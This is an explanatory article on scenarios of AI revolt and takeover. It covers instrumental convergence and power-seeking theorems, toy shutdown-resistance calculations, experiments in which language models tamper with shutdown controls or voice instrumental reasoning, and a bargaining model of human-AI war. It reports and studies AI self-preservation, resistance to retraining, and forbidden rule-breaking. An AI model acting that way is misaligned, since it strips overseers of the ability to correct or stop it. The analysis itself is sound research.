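# How advanced AI might treat its makers and human societies: scenarios of revolt, space colonisation and shutdown

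## The scenarios, their history and their terms

Scenarios about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and its makers describe what might happen if people built machines as capable as themselves, or more so. Novelists, mathematicians and, more recently, government departments have been writing them for over 160 years. Most belong to one of four families, each a group of scenarios that share one causal chain and so rest on the same assumptions. In the first, AI turns on the people who built it. In the second, AI ends up in control without a fight, often because people hand over one task after another. In the third, AI settles other worlds while humans oversee the work. In the fourth, people keep AI in check by disconnecting it, limiting what it can store or switching it off. Two stories with the same ending can belong to different families if they reach it by different means.

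### Basic terms

Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most kinds of intellectual work. It need not be conscious. A superintelligence would greatly exceed the best humans in nearly every field. An AI agent uses tools to take actions over many steps, rather than only answering questions.

An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Misalignment matters much less while human oversight works, meaning that people can see what an AI does, correct it and stop it. A corrigible AI is disposed to accept such correction, including shutdown. Loss of control occurs when oversight no longer constrains a system adequately.

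A revolt is deliberate action by an AI to end or defeat its makers' authority over it. A takeover is a transfer of decisive power from humans to AI, by revolt or otherwise. People often use the two words interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion because a takeover can happen without any machine disobeying anyone, and a revolt can fail and leave people in charge.

Disconnection, storage limits and kill switches are ways to restrain an AI system. Disconnection cuts the system off from networks and outside devices, either as a precaution or in an emergency. Storage limits cap what an AI may store or send out, including its memory and copies of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so turning off one computer may not turn off the AI. A kill switch is any arrangement that lets people quickly stop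 an AI system from running.

### Stories and chains of assumptions

A scenario describes what could follow if certain conditions hold. It is not a forecast, as professional scenario writers usually stress. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the Government Office for Science, gives British officials five futures to test policies against and leaves the likelihood of each out of scope. To create the original set in 2023, the Office chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. It discarded the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. Because the scenarios were not chosen for their probability, a bad ending in one of the five does not mean that the chance of a bad ending is one in five.

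Stories have a further problem. They persuade through detail, yet every added detail can only lower the chance that events will go exactly that way. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, tell one in which a social media company's AI realises that people might shut it off. It sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of another AI company, and the employee hands over a copy of a more general system. War follows, and in the end extermination. Nobody can test the bag of cash, and nothing much depends on it. What the story does depend on is something like this:

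1. Training leaves an AI with something that works like a wish to keep running.
2. The AI gets hold of abilities that people meant to keep from it.
3. It seizes networks and robots before anyone stops it.
4. It wins the war that follows, with the help of human allies.
5. Once machines can run the economy alone, it kills the remaining people rather than leaving them be.

One can examine these claims separately. Experimenters can look for self-preserving behaviour in present systems, and security engineers can try to steal a model. The claim about extermination is harder to test and rests mostly on argument. But if any of the five claims is false, this particular chain stops there.

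Suppose a reader finds each step 80% likely, given that the earlier ones have happened. (The figure is only for illustration; Critch and Tsimerman attach no probabilities to the steps.) The chance of the whole chain is then

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.8^5 \approx 0.33,$$

or about 33%. Five steps that each look quite likely add up to something that probably won't happen.

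That calculation depends on estimating each step's probability "given that the earlier ones have happened", because steps in a scenario are seldom independent. An AI clever enough to get past a company's security is also more likely to do well in a war, so someone who assumes the theft has succeeded should raise their estimate of the AI's chance of victory. An earlier step can also make a later one less likely. If people notice the theft, they will be on guard, and the AI will find it harder to seize networks. If 80% were instead each step's probability without assuming the others, with no information about how the steps were related, the chance of all five happening could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. It would be 80% if the steps always happened or failed together, and 0% if no two ever failed in the same case, since five separate 20% failures would cover every case.

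Splitting a scenario into many steps can make it look less likely than it is if people don't raise the later estimates to account for the earlier steps having happened. For example, dividing the same scenario into ten steps and giving each an 80% chance produces an overall probability of 11%. A step belongs in the chain only if it could still fail after the earlier ones had held.

The total probability rises again when several routes lead to the same outcome. If each route has a 33% chance and they are independent, the chance that at least one leads to the outcome is about 55% with two routes and about 70% with three. Real routes usually share assumptions, such as AI becoming very capable at all, which makes the increase smaller, but the total can never be lower than the probability of the most likely route. Critch and Tsimerman describe five routes to the same disaster, and only one involves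 an AI that intends to kill, so showing that no AI would ever want to do so would rule out only that route.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, comes closest to putting this into practice. It lists each scenario's baseline assumptions before the storyline so that readers can check them as time passes. In one scenario, The Plateau, AI capabilities hit a ceiling and agents lose track during long tasks. Later measurements cast doubt on that assumption. The Government Office for Science cites figures from METR, which evaluates AI systems, showing that the length of software task leading models complete about half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The Office adds that the measure covers one kind of task at partial reliability and doesn't imply the same autonomy elsewhere.

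### From Butler to Good

The idea predates the computer. Samuel Butler, a young Englishman living in New Zealand, had read Darwin's *Origin of Species* soon after it came out. On 13 June 1863 he published a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, in a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. He argued that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had, and that people were building their own successors. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, by Taylor and Dorin, traces how the argument developed. Butler expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and to be treated decently because machines would still need humans to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring. He then noticed that machines were already making other machines, which threatened that dependence. Singularity Weblog's *Samuel Butler and the Technological Singularity*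 quotes his remedy: "War to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them."

Butler changed his mind more than once. In a letter of 1865 he treated machines as beneficial extensions of the human body. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872) the danger comes from the market. People put labour and thought into making machines breed better because they believe it is in their interest, and the machines advance without fighting. Both the violent and the peaceful takeover scenarios therefore have precedents in Butler, who doesn't seem to have settled on either.

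Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) brought the word "robot" into English and depicted a revolt of artificial workers. Among the writers Taylor and Dorin reviewed, only Čapek gave much thought to whether humans might control the machines' reproduction. Most of the others took the rise of the machines as inevitable. In 1929, the crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined hollow globes in space, about ten miles across, each home to twenty or thirty thousand people and able to build further globes. Philip K. Dick's story *Autofac* (1955) ended with self-reproducing factories sending their seeds into space without people. A spacecraft or factory that builds copies of itself from local material is now called a self-replicating probe.

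After the first computers appeared, people who built or programmed them took up the subject. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, argued in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He cited *Erewhon* and concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments by Muehlhauser, 2012). In another radio talk that year, he allowed that people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", although he thought the species would still feel humbled. The period he spoke of was the next millennium.

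Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, doubted that an off switch would be enough to control a machine. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts from programs that learned to play checkers and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener argued that a person can correct a machine only after understanding what it is doing, and may not understand it until long after the machine has finished. He compared this to ataxia, a condition in which the muscles work but the patient falls over because the brain doesn't receive information about the body's position. A working off switch is similarly useless to someone who doesn't know when to use it. In his example, a factory programmed for maximum output makes a huge number of unsaleable bottles before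 its owner learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

None of that involves malice, but Wiener had a second argument that is closer to revolt. People want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and he held that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". His example was the clever Greek slave who ends up running his Roman master's affairs. This is weak evidence about machines, because a human slave already has interests of his own and a machine may not. The main dispute is still whether capable machines would develop such interests.

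Many later scenarios rely on a mechanism proposed by the British mathematician Irving John Good. His paper (Good, 1966), which History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* dates to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

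Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage tend to leave out that proviso, along with the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good was enthusiastic about the machine on one condition, that it provide the method of controlling it. That condition is odd because people would have to trust the machine before they had the means to check it.

### Five ways of sorting the futures

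Later authors have tried to classify these scenarios. The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* describes twelve outcomes, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a line or two. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, proposes five worlds in a format borrowed from a well-known essay on computational complexity. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts the opinions of experts. These three lists, Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy and the scenarios of Özcan and colleagues don't match one another, because each addresses a different question.

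| List | Question it sorts on | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, in Conn's summary | What kind of world do people end up in? | Libertarian Utopia, Benevolent Dictator, Egalitarian Utopia, Gatekeeper, Protector God, Enslaved God, Conquerors, Descendants, Zookeeper, 1984, Reversion, Self-destruction |
| Aaronson and Barak | How far does AI go, and is the result good or bad? | AI-Fizzle, Futurama, AI-Dystopia, Singularia, Paperclipalypse |
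| Critch and Tsimerman | Who, if anyone, intends to kill? | Nobody, states, institutions, individuals, AI |
| Amadori and colleagues | How fast will AI advance, and can people keep it under control? | Dominance, extinction, replacement |
| Özcan and colleagues | How fast does AI advance, and how concentrated is its development? | Five scenarios, among them The Plateau and Big AI |

Tegmark's list classifies futures by their outcome. In three of them superintelligence never appears, because a surveillance state forbids it, people return to a pre-technological life, or humanity destroys itself first. This breadth makes the list good for considering which future one would want, but it is less useful for predicting what will happen. Several quite different chains of events could lead to "Conquerors", in which AI gets rid of humanity, and the label doesn't distinguish them.

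Aaronson and Barak state the assumptions behind their scenarios, which shows where the disagreements lie. Futurama and AI-Dystopia involve nearly the same technology. In both, AI remains a tool and transforms the economy, but the scenarios differ in who benefits. Aaronson and Barak concede that some people might call a future Futurama while others call the same future AI-Dystopia. Singularia and Paperclipalypse both assume AI that improves itself without human data or hardware and acts on its own goals. It treats people kindly in Singularia and wipes them out in Paperclipalypse, which is named after the stock example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips.

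Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would kill everyone, objected in the comments that the chain doesn't need such a peculiar goal. An AI could have thousands of desires, most of them easily satisfied, and people would fare no better if the rest required all the matter in reach and none required human happiness. Barak replied that he doubted an AI would want everything. He argued that most humans recoil from any aim that would use up the whole Earth, and that an intelligent system facing an uncertain future would have reason to conserve other species rather than destroy them. They didn't settle the question, but they were disagreeing about one identifiable assumption, which rarely happens when people argue about a story.

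Critch and Tsimerman claim that their five categories are exhaustive, and they make them mutually exclusive by putting each case in the first category that fits. The categories cover only omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, so they leave out a future in which people live on comfortably without any power. The distinction between intended and unintended omnicide is also slightly unclear. In their "unintentional" story, machines cover farmland with solar panels until most people starve, but they also kill violent protesters as pests.

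Amadori and colleagues sort opinion into doctrines. The dominance doctrine holds that whoever first builds superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a position strong enough to overpower all rivals. The extinction doctrine largely shares that view of the pace of progress but rejects one assumption, that the builders could keep control of what they had built. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over a large share of human work without overturning civilisation. Amadori and colleagues admit that the boundaries between doctrines are not sharp and that many experts hedge across them. Özcan and colleagues instead sort futures by speed and concentration. Neither axis concerns what an AI would want, so a future's place on their chart doesn't show whether a revolt is likely in it.

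### Four questions

Four other questions distinguish the families of scenarios more clearly, but they apply only if advanced AI arrives.

An AI would revolt only if it had a reason to oppose its makers. The best-known argument that it would have one is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, requires no such motive. Evidence that AI systems are well disposed towards people therefore makes revolt seem less likely but has little bearing on gradual disempowerment.

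An AI with a motive to revolt but not the means to win would fail, and its attempt might even help people by warning them. Amadori and colleagues discuss decisive advantage mainly as something a state might gain. An AI acting for itself would start from a weaker position, without an army or territory, though it might have human allies, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story.

Even a strong argument that AI could take control does not establish how it would then treat people, or that it would kill anyone. Butler tied good treatment to the machines' need for human labour, and Tegmark's outcomes range from extermination to attentive care.

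The scenarios also raise the question of whether people could stop an advanced AI. Turing's power switch and Wiener's doubt about it bear on this question, as do disconnection, storage limits and kill switches. The settlement of other worlds is also relevant because oversight depends on messages arriving in time, and a command from Earth would take more than four years to reach even the nearest star beyond the Sun.

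## Revolt as a means to some other goal

Researchers who worry about revolt mostly think an AI might resist its makers because they are in the way of its goal. Machines in films usually rebel because they hate people or want to live. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found that nearly all careful accounts of superintelligence reject the robot uprising and attribute the danger to indifference. If instrumental convergence holds, almost any goal could bring an AI into conflict with its makers, even if its job is harmless.

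### From a harmless goal to resistance

In March 2008 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a short conference talk, which he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), about a robot that plays chess. He assumed that an intelligent system has some goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. A robot that is switched off plays no more chess, so any plan that leads to being switched off scores badly against its only goal. Once the robot can foresee this and do something about it, comparing plans will lead it to try to stay on, even if it has no fear of death.

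The chess-playing robot would also have reason to acquire more computers, energy and raw material, since these would help it play more games or better ones. If its only goal is chess, it has no reason to care who owns them. Omohundro expected it to break into other machines and copy itself, behaving "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

The same reasoning gives an AI a reason to resist correction. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them, after which it works against everything it used to value. An AI that can foresee such a change has a reason to prevent it, even when the person making the change is an engineer fixing a mistake, because the AI judges the change by its present goal.

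He called these tendencies drives. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, defines them in its abstract as tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted, so even the original argument left room for designers to build an AI differently. He was pessimistic about crude countermeasures, though, because an AI with a reason to get past a barrier would treat it as another problem to solve.

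In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) divided the argument into two theses, which he defended in turn. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A very clever AI might want only to count grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed survival, keeping one's goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. One of his examples is an AI that calculates digits of pi. It cooperates with people while cooperation brings the most digits. With the same goal, it turns on them if it ever expects more digits from a world without people.

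Survival is a slightly odd item on that list because software can copy itself. An AI that cares only about its goal loses little when one copy stops, provided something else carries on the work. Bostrom concluded that preserving the goal is in a sense more fundamental than preserving the agent. Such an AI might let an engineer turn off a server but still resist retraining.

The argument that an AI would seek unlimited resources is weaker. Bostrom considers an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again to be sure, then gather more resources for further checks, as long as this didn't require giving up anything it valued. But Bostrom accepts that further expansion may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks the technology to expand easily or has rivals of similar power.

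The route from a harmless goal to revolt therefore needs at least these assumptions:

1. The AI has a goal that reaches some way into the future, and it chooses actions by how well they serve that goal.
2. It works out that shutdown or correction would leave the goal less well served.
3. It has some way to resist that costs less than it gains.
4. Nothing else it values, such as obedience or people's welfare, outweighs the gain.

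Omohundro and Bostrom argue mostly that a capable AI would recognise that staying switched on helps it achieve its goals. Much of the recent dispute is about whether its other values would stop it from acting to stay on.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalises part of the argument using a standard mathematical model called a Markov decision process. The model has a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward function, which gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

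They then defined the power an agent has in a state $s$ as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the total reward an optimal policy would collect, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Turner and colleagues subtract $R(s)$ because the agent had no control over where it started, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If the rewards are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can move to either of two states and stay there has power 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

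The theorems concern what holds for "most" reward functions, which is defined by shuffling which state gets which reward. One action is optimal for most reward functions, compared with another, if at least as many shuffles of any given reward function favour it as favour the other. Turner and colleagues proved that an action tends to be optimal in this sense when the futures it leaves open include a copy of the futures that the other leaves open, provided a further condition holds about which states the agent could reach by other actions. The proof pairs each shuffle that favours the action with fewer options with one that favours the action with more, obtained by swapping the matching states. At least as many shuffles therefore favour the action with more options.

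Their result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise average reward over the very long run. If such agents have other places to settle, they tend not to end up in any particular state where they would stay for ever. Shutdown is such a state, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but varying what earns points. Death leads to a single "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of outcomes. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised the bound in a small example from at least half of the shuffles to at least three-quarters, and suggested that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die at once.

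These theorems cover less than the title suggests. They apply only to an agent that behaves optimally in a finite, fully observable world with certain symmetries. Turner and colleagues point out that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect the main conclusions to carry over, but write that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of everyone else, which is the step that matters most for revolt.

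Seeking power is not always the best policy, even inside the model. In one example, the route with more power (3/4 against 2/3) is a detour and is the best choice for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

### A toy case with ten outcomes

The idea behind the shutdown result fits into a much smaller example. Suppose an AI faces one decision. If it lets its makers switch it off, the world ends up in one particular outcome. If it stays on, it can bring about whichever it likes of nine others. Now give each of the ten outcomes a value by drawing a number at random, independently and from the same continuous distribution. No outcome has an advantage, so each has one chance in ten of being the best:

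$$P(\text{best outcome requires staying on})=\frac{9}{10}=90\%.$$

With nine possible outcomes besides shutdown, the AI does better by resisting in nine cases out of ten, even though it places no value on its own survival. With 99 such outcomes, it would do better by resisting in 99% of cases. The shape of the distribution doesn't affect these figures.

But nobody chooses an AI's values by lottery. Developers train a system towards behaviour they like, and they can try to make shutdown attractive when people ask for it. Suppose the random values lie evenly between 0 and 1 and training adds a bonus $b$ to the shutdown outcome. The chance that shutdown is now the best outcome is

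$$P(\text{shutdown is best})=b+\frac{1-b^{10}}{10}.$$

The first term is the chance that the bonus lifts shutdown's value above 1, the maximum for any other outcome. The second is the chance that shutdown's value stays below 1 but still exceeds the other nine. The formula gives the original 10% when there is no bonus. With a bonus of 0.5 it gives about 60%, so the AI has a reason to resist in only about 40% of cases.

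Whatever the AI would lose by resisting enters the calculation in the same way. The 90% figure assumes that it would lose nothing. If fighting off its makers would instead lower its payoff by 0.5, the AI does better by accepting shutdown in 60% of cases, even with purely random values and no special training.

Training can also make things worse. If developers reward an AI only for completed tasks, shutdown may rank last every time, because an AI that is off completes none, and the 90% would become 100%. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, so a random shuffle poorly describes the rewards they will produce, but the researchers warn that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to find. The toy case can't settle how hard, because that depends on engineering.

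The counting itself is also open to some doubt. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave, but it can move between any number of states inside, each tied to some idle process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. In the toy case, splitting shutdown into 81 such states would put 81 of the 90 outcomes in Dreamland, so the best outcome would have a 90% chance of being there.

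Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If AIs would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy fix for the whole problem. If AIs would instead see that all those states amount to the same thing, the number of states on each side doesn't reliably predict behaviour, and the argument about shutdown loses its support too. One can reply that the nine outcomes beyond shutdown differ in ways that usually matter to goals, whereas 81 ways of counting sheep do not. This seems right, but it relies on knowing something about the AI's goals, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed to work without that knowledge.

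### Human drives and machine goals

A common objection is that this reasoning projects human nature onto machines. Turner and colleagues attribute this view to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, writing with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, and to the psychologist Steven Pinker. The strongest version of the objection concerns evolution. According to this version, people seek dominance because they descend from social animals that left more offspring by dominating others. Intelligence is a separate ability, and an engineer can build it without adding that ambition, so a machine would not want power just because it was intelligent.

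Bostrom agrees with nearly all of this. His paper opens with a warning against anthropomorphism and borrows an example from Yudkowsky. Old magazine covers showed an insect-like alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, which assumes that the alien would find her attractive. Bostrom argues that an AI's motives could be much less human than those of an alien, which at least evolved. The pi-calculating AI has no ambition, and if it takes over, it does so because that lets it calculate more digits. The complaint therefore applies to the films but mostly not to the argument.

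A subtler and stronger version of this objection is that people may be projecting single-mindedness onto machines, picturing an agent with a fixed set of goals that governs everything it does. Thorstad notes that many arguments for convergence assume something close to this, and that it is not obviously true of AI. Omohundro defended the assumption by arguing that inconsistent agents lose out. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and pay for every trip, so a self-improving AI would remove such flaws. Bostrom himself is less sure, because an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them and may save effort.

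The better defence of the assumption that advanced AI will have persistent goals is commercial. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) grants that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are not very goal-directed on their own. But people build them into AI agents that pursue a user's objective, because such agents can replace human labour. If that trend continues, advanced AI will have persistent goals even if the underlying models do not.

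The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has a different doubt. He argues that the AI that turns the world into strawberry fields because someone asked for strawberries is a portrait of the companies whose founders worry about it. These companies pursue growth at any cost, and their founders imagine that a superior intelligence would do the same. Chiang thinks a really intelligent being would have the insight to step back and ask whether its goal made sense. Bostrom would answer that his thesis uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so an AI could understand that its makers would be appalled and still have no reason to care. Chiang's comparison also supports the other side a little, since companies pursue money without hating anyone. But companies are constrained by laws that others can enforce and by employees who sometimes refuse to go along.

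### A useful thing that an agent still won't do

The most developed criticism comes from philosophers who accept that power is useful but deny that much follows from this. Thorstad divides Bostrom's thesis into the claim that certain means would help with a wide range of goals and the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue those means. He uses money to show that the first can be true without the second. Money would help him with many of his goals, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

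Showing that AI agents will pursue power wouldn't be enough to show that they would cause a catastrophe. Most people want a salary, few would rob for a fortune, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Anyone who predicts that AI will disempower everyone has to show that it would want power to that degree, and Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems do so. He objects that the theorems rely on shuffled versions of an agent's values, while an agent acts on the values it has.

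Critics could reply that the bank example assumes an AI would have scruples, which is the point in dispute. Researchers have several examples of training that went wrong. In one, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad answers that these cases involve very simple systems and that language models understand instructions far better. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model that can state a moral objection in conversation may not act on it during a long task.

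Thorstad also reports an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who agrees that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. Gallow doubts that disempowering humanity would help them do so, because an AI with fewer agents to deal with might have fewer options. This is a fair point against extermination, but a weaker one against a milder revolt in which an AI takes control of the off switch and leaves people otherwise free to trade, talk and invent things. Gallow also argues that an agent can prefer to keep an option open without preferring to make it as secure as possible, so an AI could value staying on without going to extremes to guarantee it. This point applies to both kinds of revolt.

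*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* takes a position between the camps. It concludes that the convergence thesis is at least partly true but may predict little, because one often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they bring without knowing what the agent wants. The thesis predicts more for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power. This fits the toy case, where large losses from resisting were enough to make shutdown the better choice. An agent that is almost sure to win would lose much less by resisting. The thesis is also hard to test, because it is most informative about systems that don't exist yet.

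### Tests on trained language models

Experimenters have nonetheless begun to look for convergent behaviour in present models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) notes that they often use a model's refusal to shut down as a stand-in for power-seeking. This measure is doubtful. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the criticism that experimenters told the models both to finish a task and to allow shutdown, so the models may be responding to conflicting instructions.

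Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to avoid that problem by using tasks that looked like ordinary office work. In one of the seven tasks, an AI agent has to preserve a training run that a cost-control system is about to stop. It can save its progress and request an extension, or it can take a shortcut by tampering with the shutdown control. Each task had eight versions, which differed in factors such as whether the rules forbade the shortcut, whether anyone was watching and whether the honest route worked. Ten models each completed every version three times, and they took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs (5.1%).

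Blocking the honest route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, whereas telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This roughly fits the instrumental argument, because the models broke rules most when they had no other way to reach the goal. The argument is less able to explain why two models from Google's Gemini family accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. If usefulness alone were enough to produce the behaviour, it should be spread more evenly across models, so differences in how companies train their models probably matter a good deal. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues use their label to describe what a model did, without specifying the cause. A model that tampers with a shutdown control may be working out how to reach a goal, or repeating a pattern from its training data.

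*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) examined training itself. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model for answers that a program can check, for instance in mathematics or coding. Because RLVR directly optimises behaviour against an objective, instrumental convergence should appear under it if convergence is a general effect of optimisation. Alparslan and colleagues gave the same 76 prompts, on topics such as evading shutdown and hiding unwanted behaviour, to 16 versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think saved at successive points in its training. Another AI model judged whether each response contained instrumental reasoning.

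| Stage of training | Share of responses with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| Before preference training and RLVR | 25.0% |
| After preference training, before RLVR | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, final version | 11.8% |

The rate rose and then fell to less than half its starting level. A larger model in the same family started at 35.5% and ended at 22.4%. This counts against the idea that more reinforcement learning always brings more power-seeking, though the exact figures deserve little trust. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only about 69% of responses on average, and on 55% when the rate peaked. Alparslan and colleagues also capped responses at 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a model that had learned to reason longer could have run out of room before reaching a conclusion the judge would have flagged.

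A more basic limit is that the test scored what the model wrote, not what it did. The training also rewarded one checkable answer at a time. A model trained that way has hardly any future to protect, so it doesn't meet the first condition of Omohundro's argument, and its results are a poor guide to agents trained on tasks lasting days.

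## Revolt as a conflict of interests between humans and AI

Older stories of revolt give the machines a grievance. In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, a factory on a remote island sells artificial workers worldwide. The robots want nothing for themselves until Dr Gall, one of the factory's scientists, secretly makes some of them more like people. He does this for Helena, who came to the island to free the robots but married the factory's manager, Domin. The altered robots no longer accept human masters, and they lead the rest in killing every human except Alquist, a builder who works with his hands as they do. They then learn that Helena has burned the instructions for making more robots. The play ends with two robots falling in love, which suggests that their kind may survive anyway.

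This revolt depends on the robots having interests of their own, feeling wronged and uniting. In Čapek's story, the robots have their own interests only because Gall gives them some, and Domin sees the danger in all robots being alike. He plans a factory in every country, each making robots of a different colour and language, so that they will hate one another as people do. The robots revolt before he can build the factories.

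In modern versions of the revolt, an AI can turn on people without believing they have treated it unjustly. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, complained that writers on AI risk had neglected the possibility that an AI would see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. They had concentrated instead on machines that carry out their instructions in unexpected ways. The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, goes further and applies the theory of war between states. He treats humans and AIs as rivals for scarce resources and asks whether they would fight even if both acted rationally.

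AIs would find it harder to revolt without a common cause. Goldstein suggests that they might start with strikes at the companies that use them, then pool resources and protect one another, and eventually tax their members. They might also fight as loosely organised guerrillas with no government. Copies of a single model might not need to organise much, since they could share the same goals. His proposed remedies include building AIs that think in very different ways and giving each a strong national identity within a human state. The second is quite close to Domin's plan in R.U.R., except that Domin wanted robots of different nations to hate each other.

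### The range of possible deals

Rivals with opposed goals still have a reason not to fight, because war destroys some of what they are fighting over. Goldstein takes this point from the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. Suppose humans and an AI both want resources worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and each side bears costs of 10 whatever the result. The AI has a 30% chance of winning. On average, fighting brings the two sides

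$$\text{AI: } 0.3\times100-10=20,\qquad \text{humans: } 0.7\times100-10=60.$$

The AI does better than it would in a war with any deal that gives it more than 20. Humans do better with any deal that leaves them more than 60, so they can give the AI up to 40. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives the AI between 20 and 40 to war. The width of that range, 20, is the total that the two sides would lose by fighting. The range exists whether or not they like each other, provided there is something they can divide.

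The range can disappear if the AI and humans disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 60% while humans still put it at 30%. The AI now demands at least 50 and humans offer at most 40. With these costs, no deal is possible once the AI's estimate of its chance exceeds the human estimate by more than 20 percentage points.

Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common. Nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of military victory, and there has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from. The two sides may also analyse the evidence very differently, and both have reason to bluff. He concedes that the difficulty of the question need not by itself make them disagree, since both might find it hard in the same way. He also expects many people to assume that AIs will always be docile. Those people would put humanity's chance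 of victory at 100% and see no need to bargain.

### Growing power and the case for striking first

A deal can also fail when both sides agree about the odds of victory, if those odds are about to change. Suppose there is a second period with another 100 to divide, and the AI's chance of victory rises from 30% in the first period to 90% in the second. A war in the first period decides who gets the resources in both periods, while a war in the second decides only who gets the resources in that period.

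If humans wait, the most they can get in the first period is the full 100. In the second, the AI could expect $0.9\times100-10=80$ from fighting, so it will accept nothing less and humans can keep at most 20. Compare that with fighting at once:

$$\text{waiting: at most } 100+20=120,\qquad \text{fighting now: } 0.7\times200-10=130.$$

Humans do better by attacking, even if the AI offers them everything it has today.

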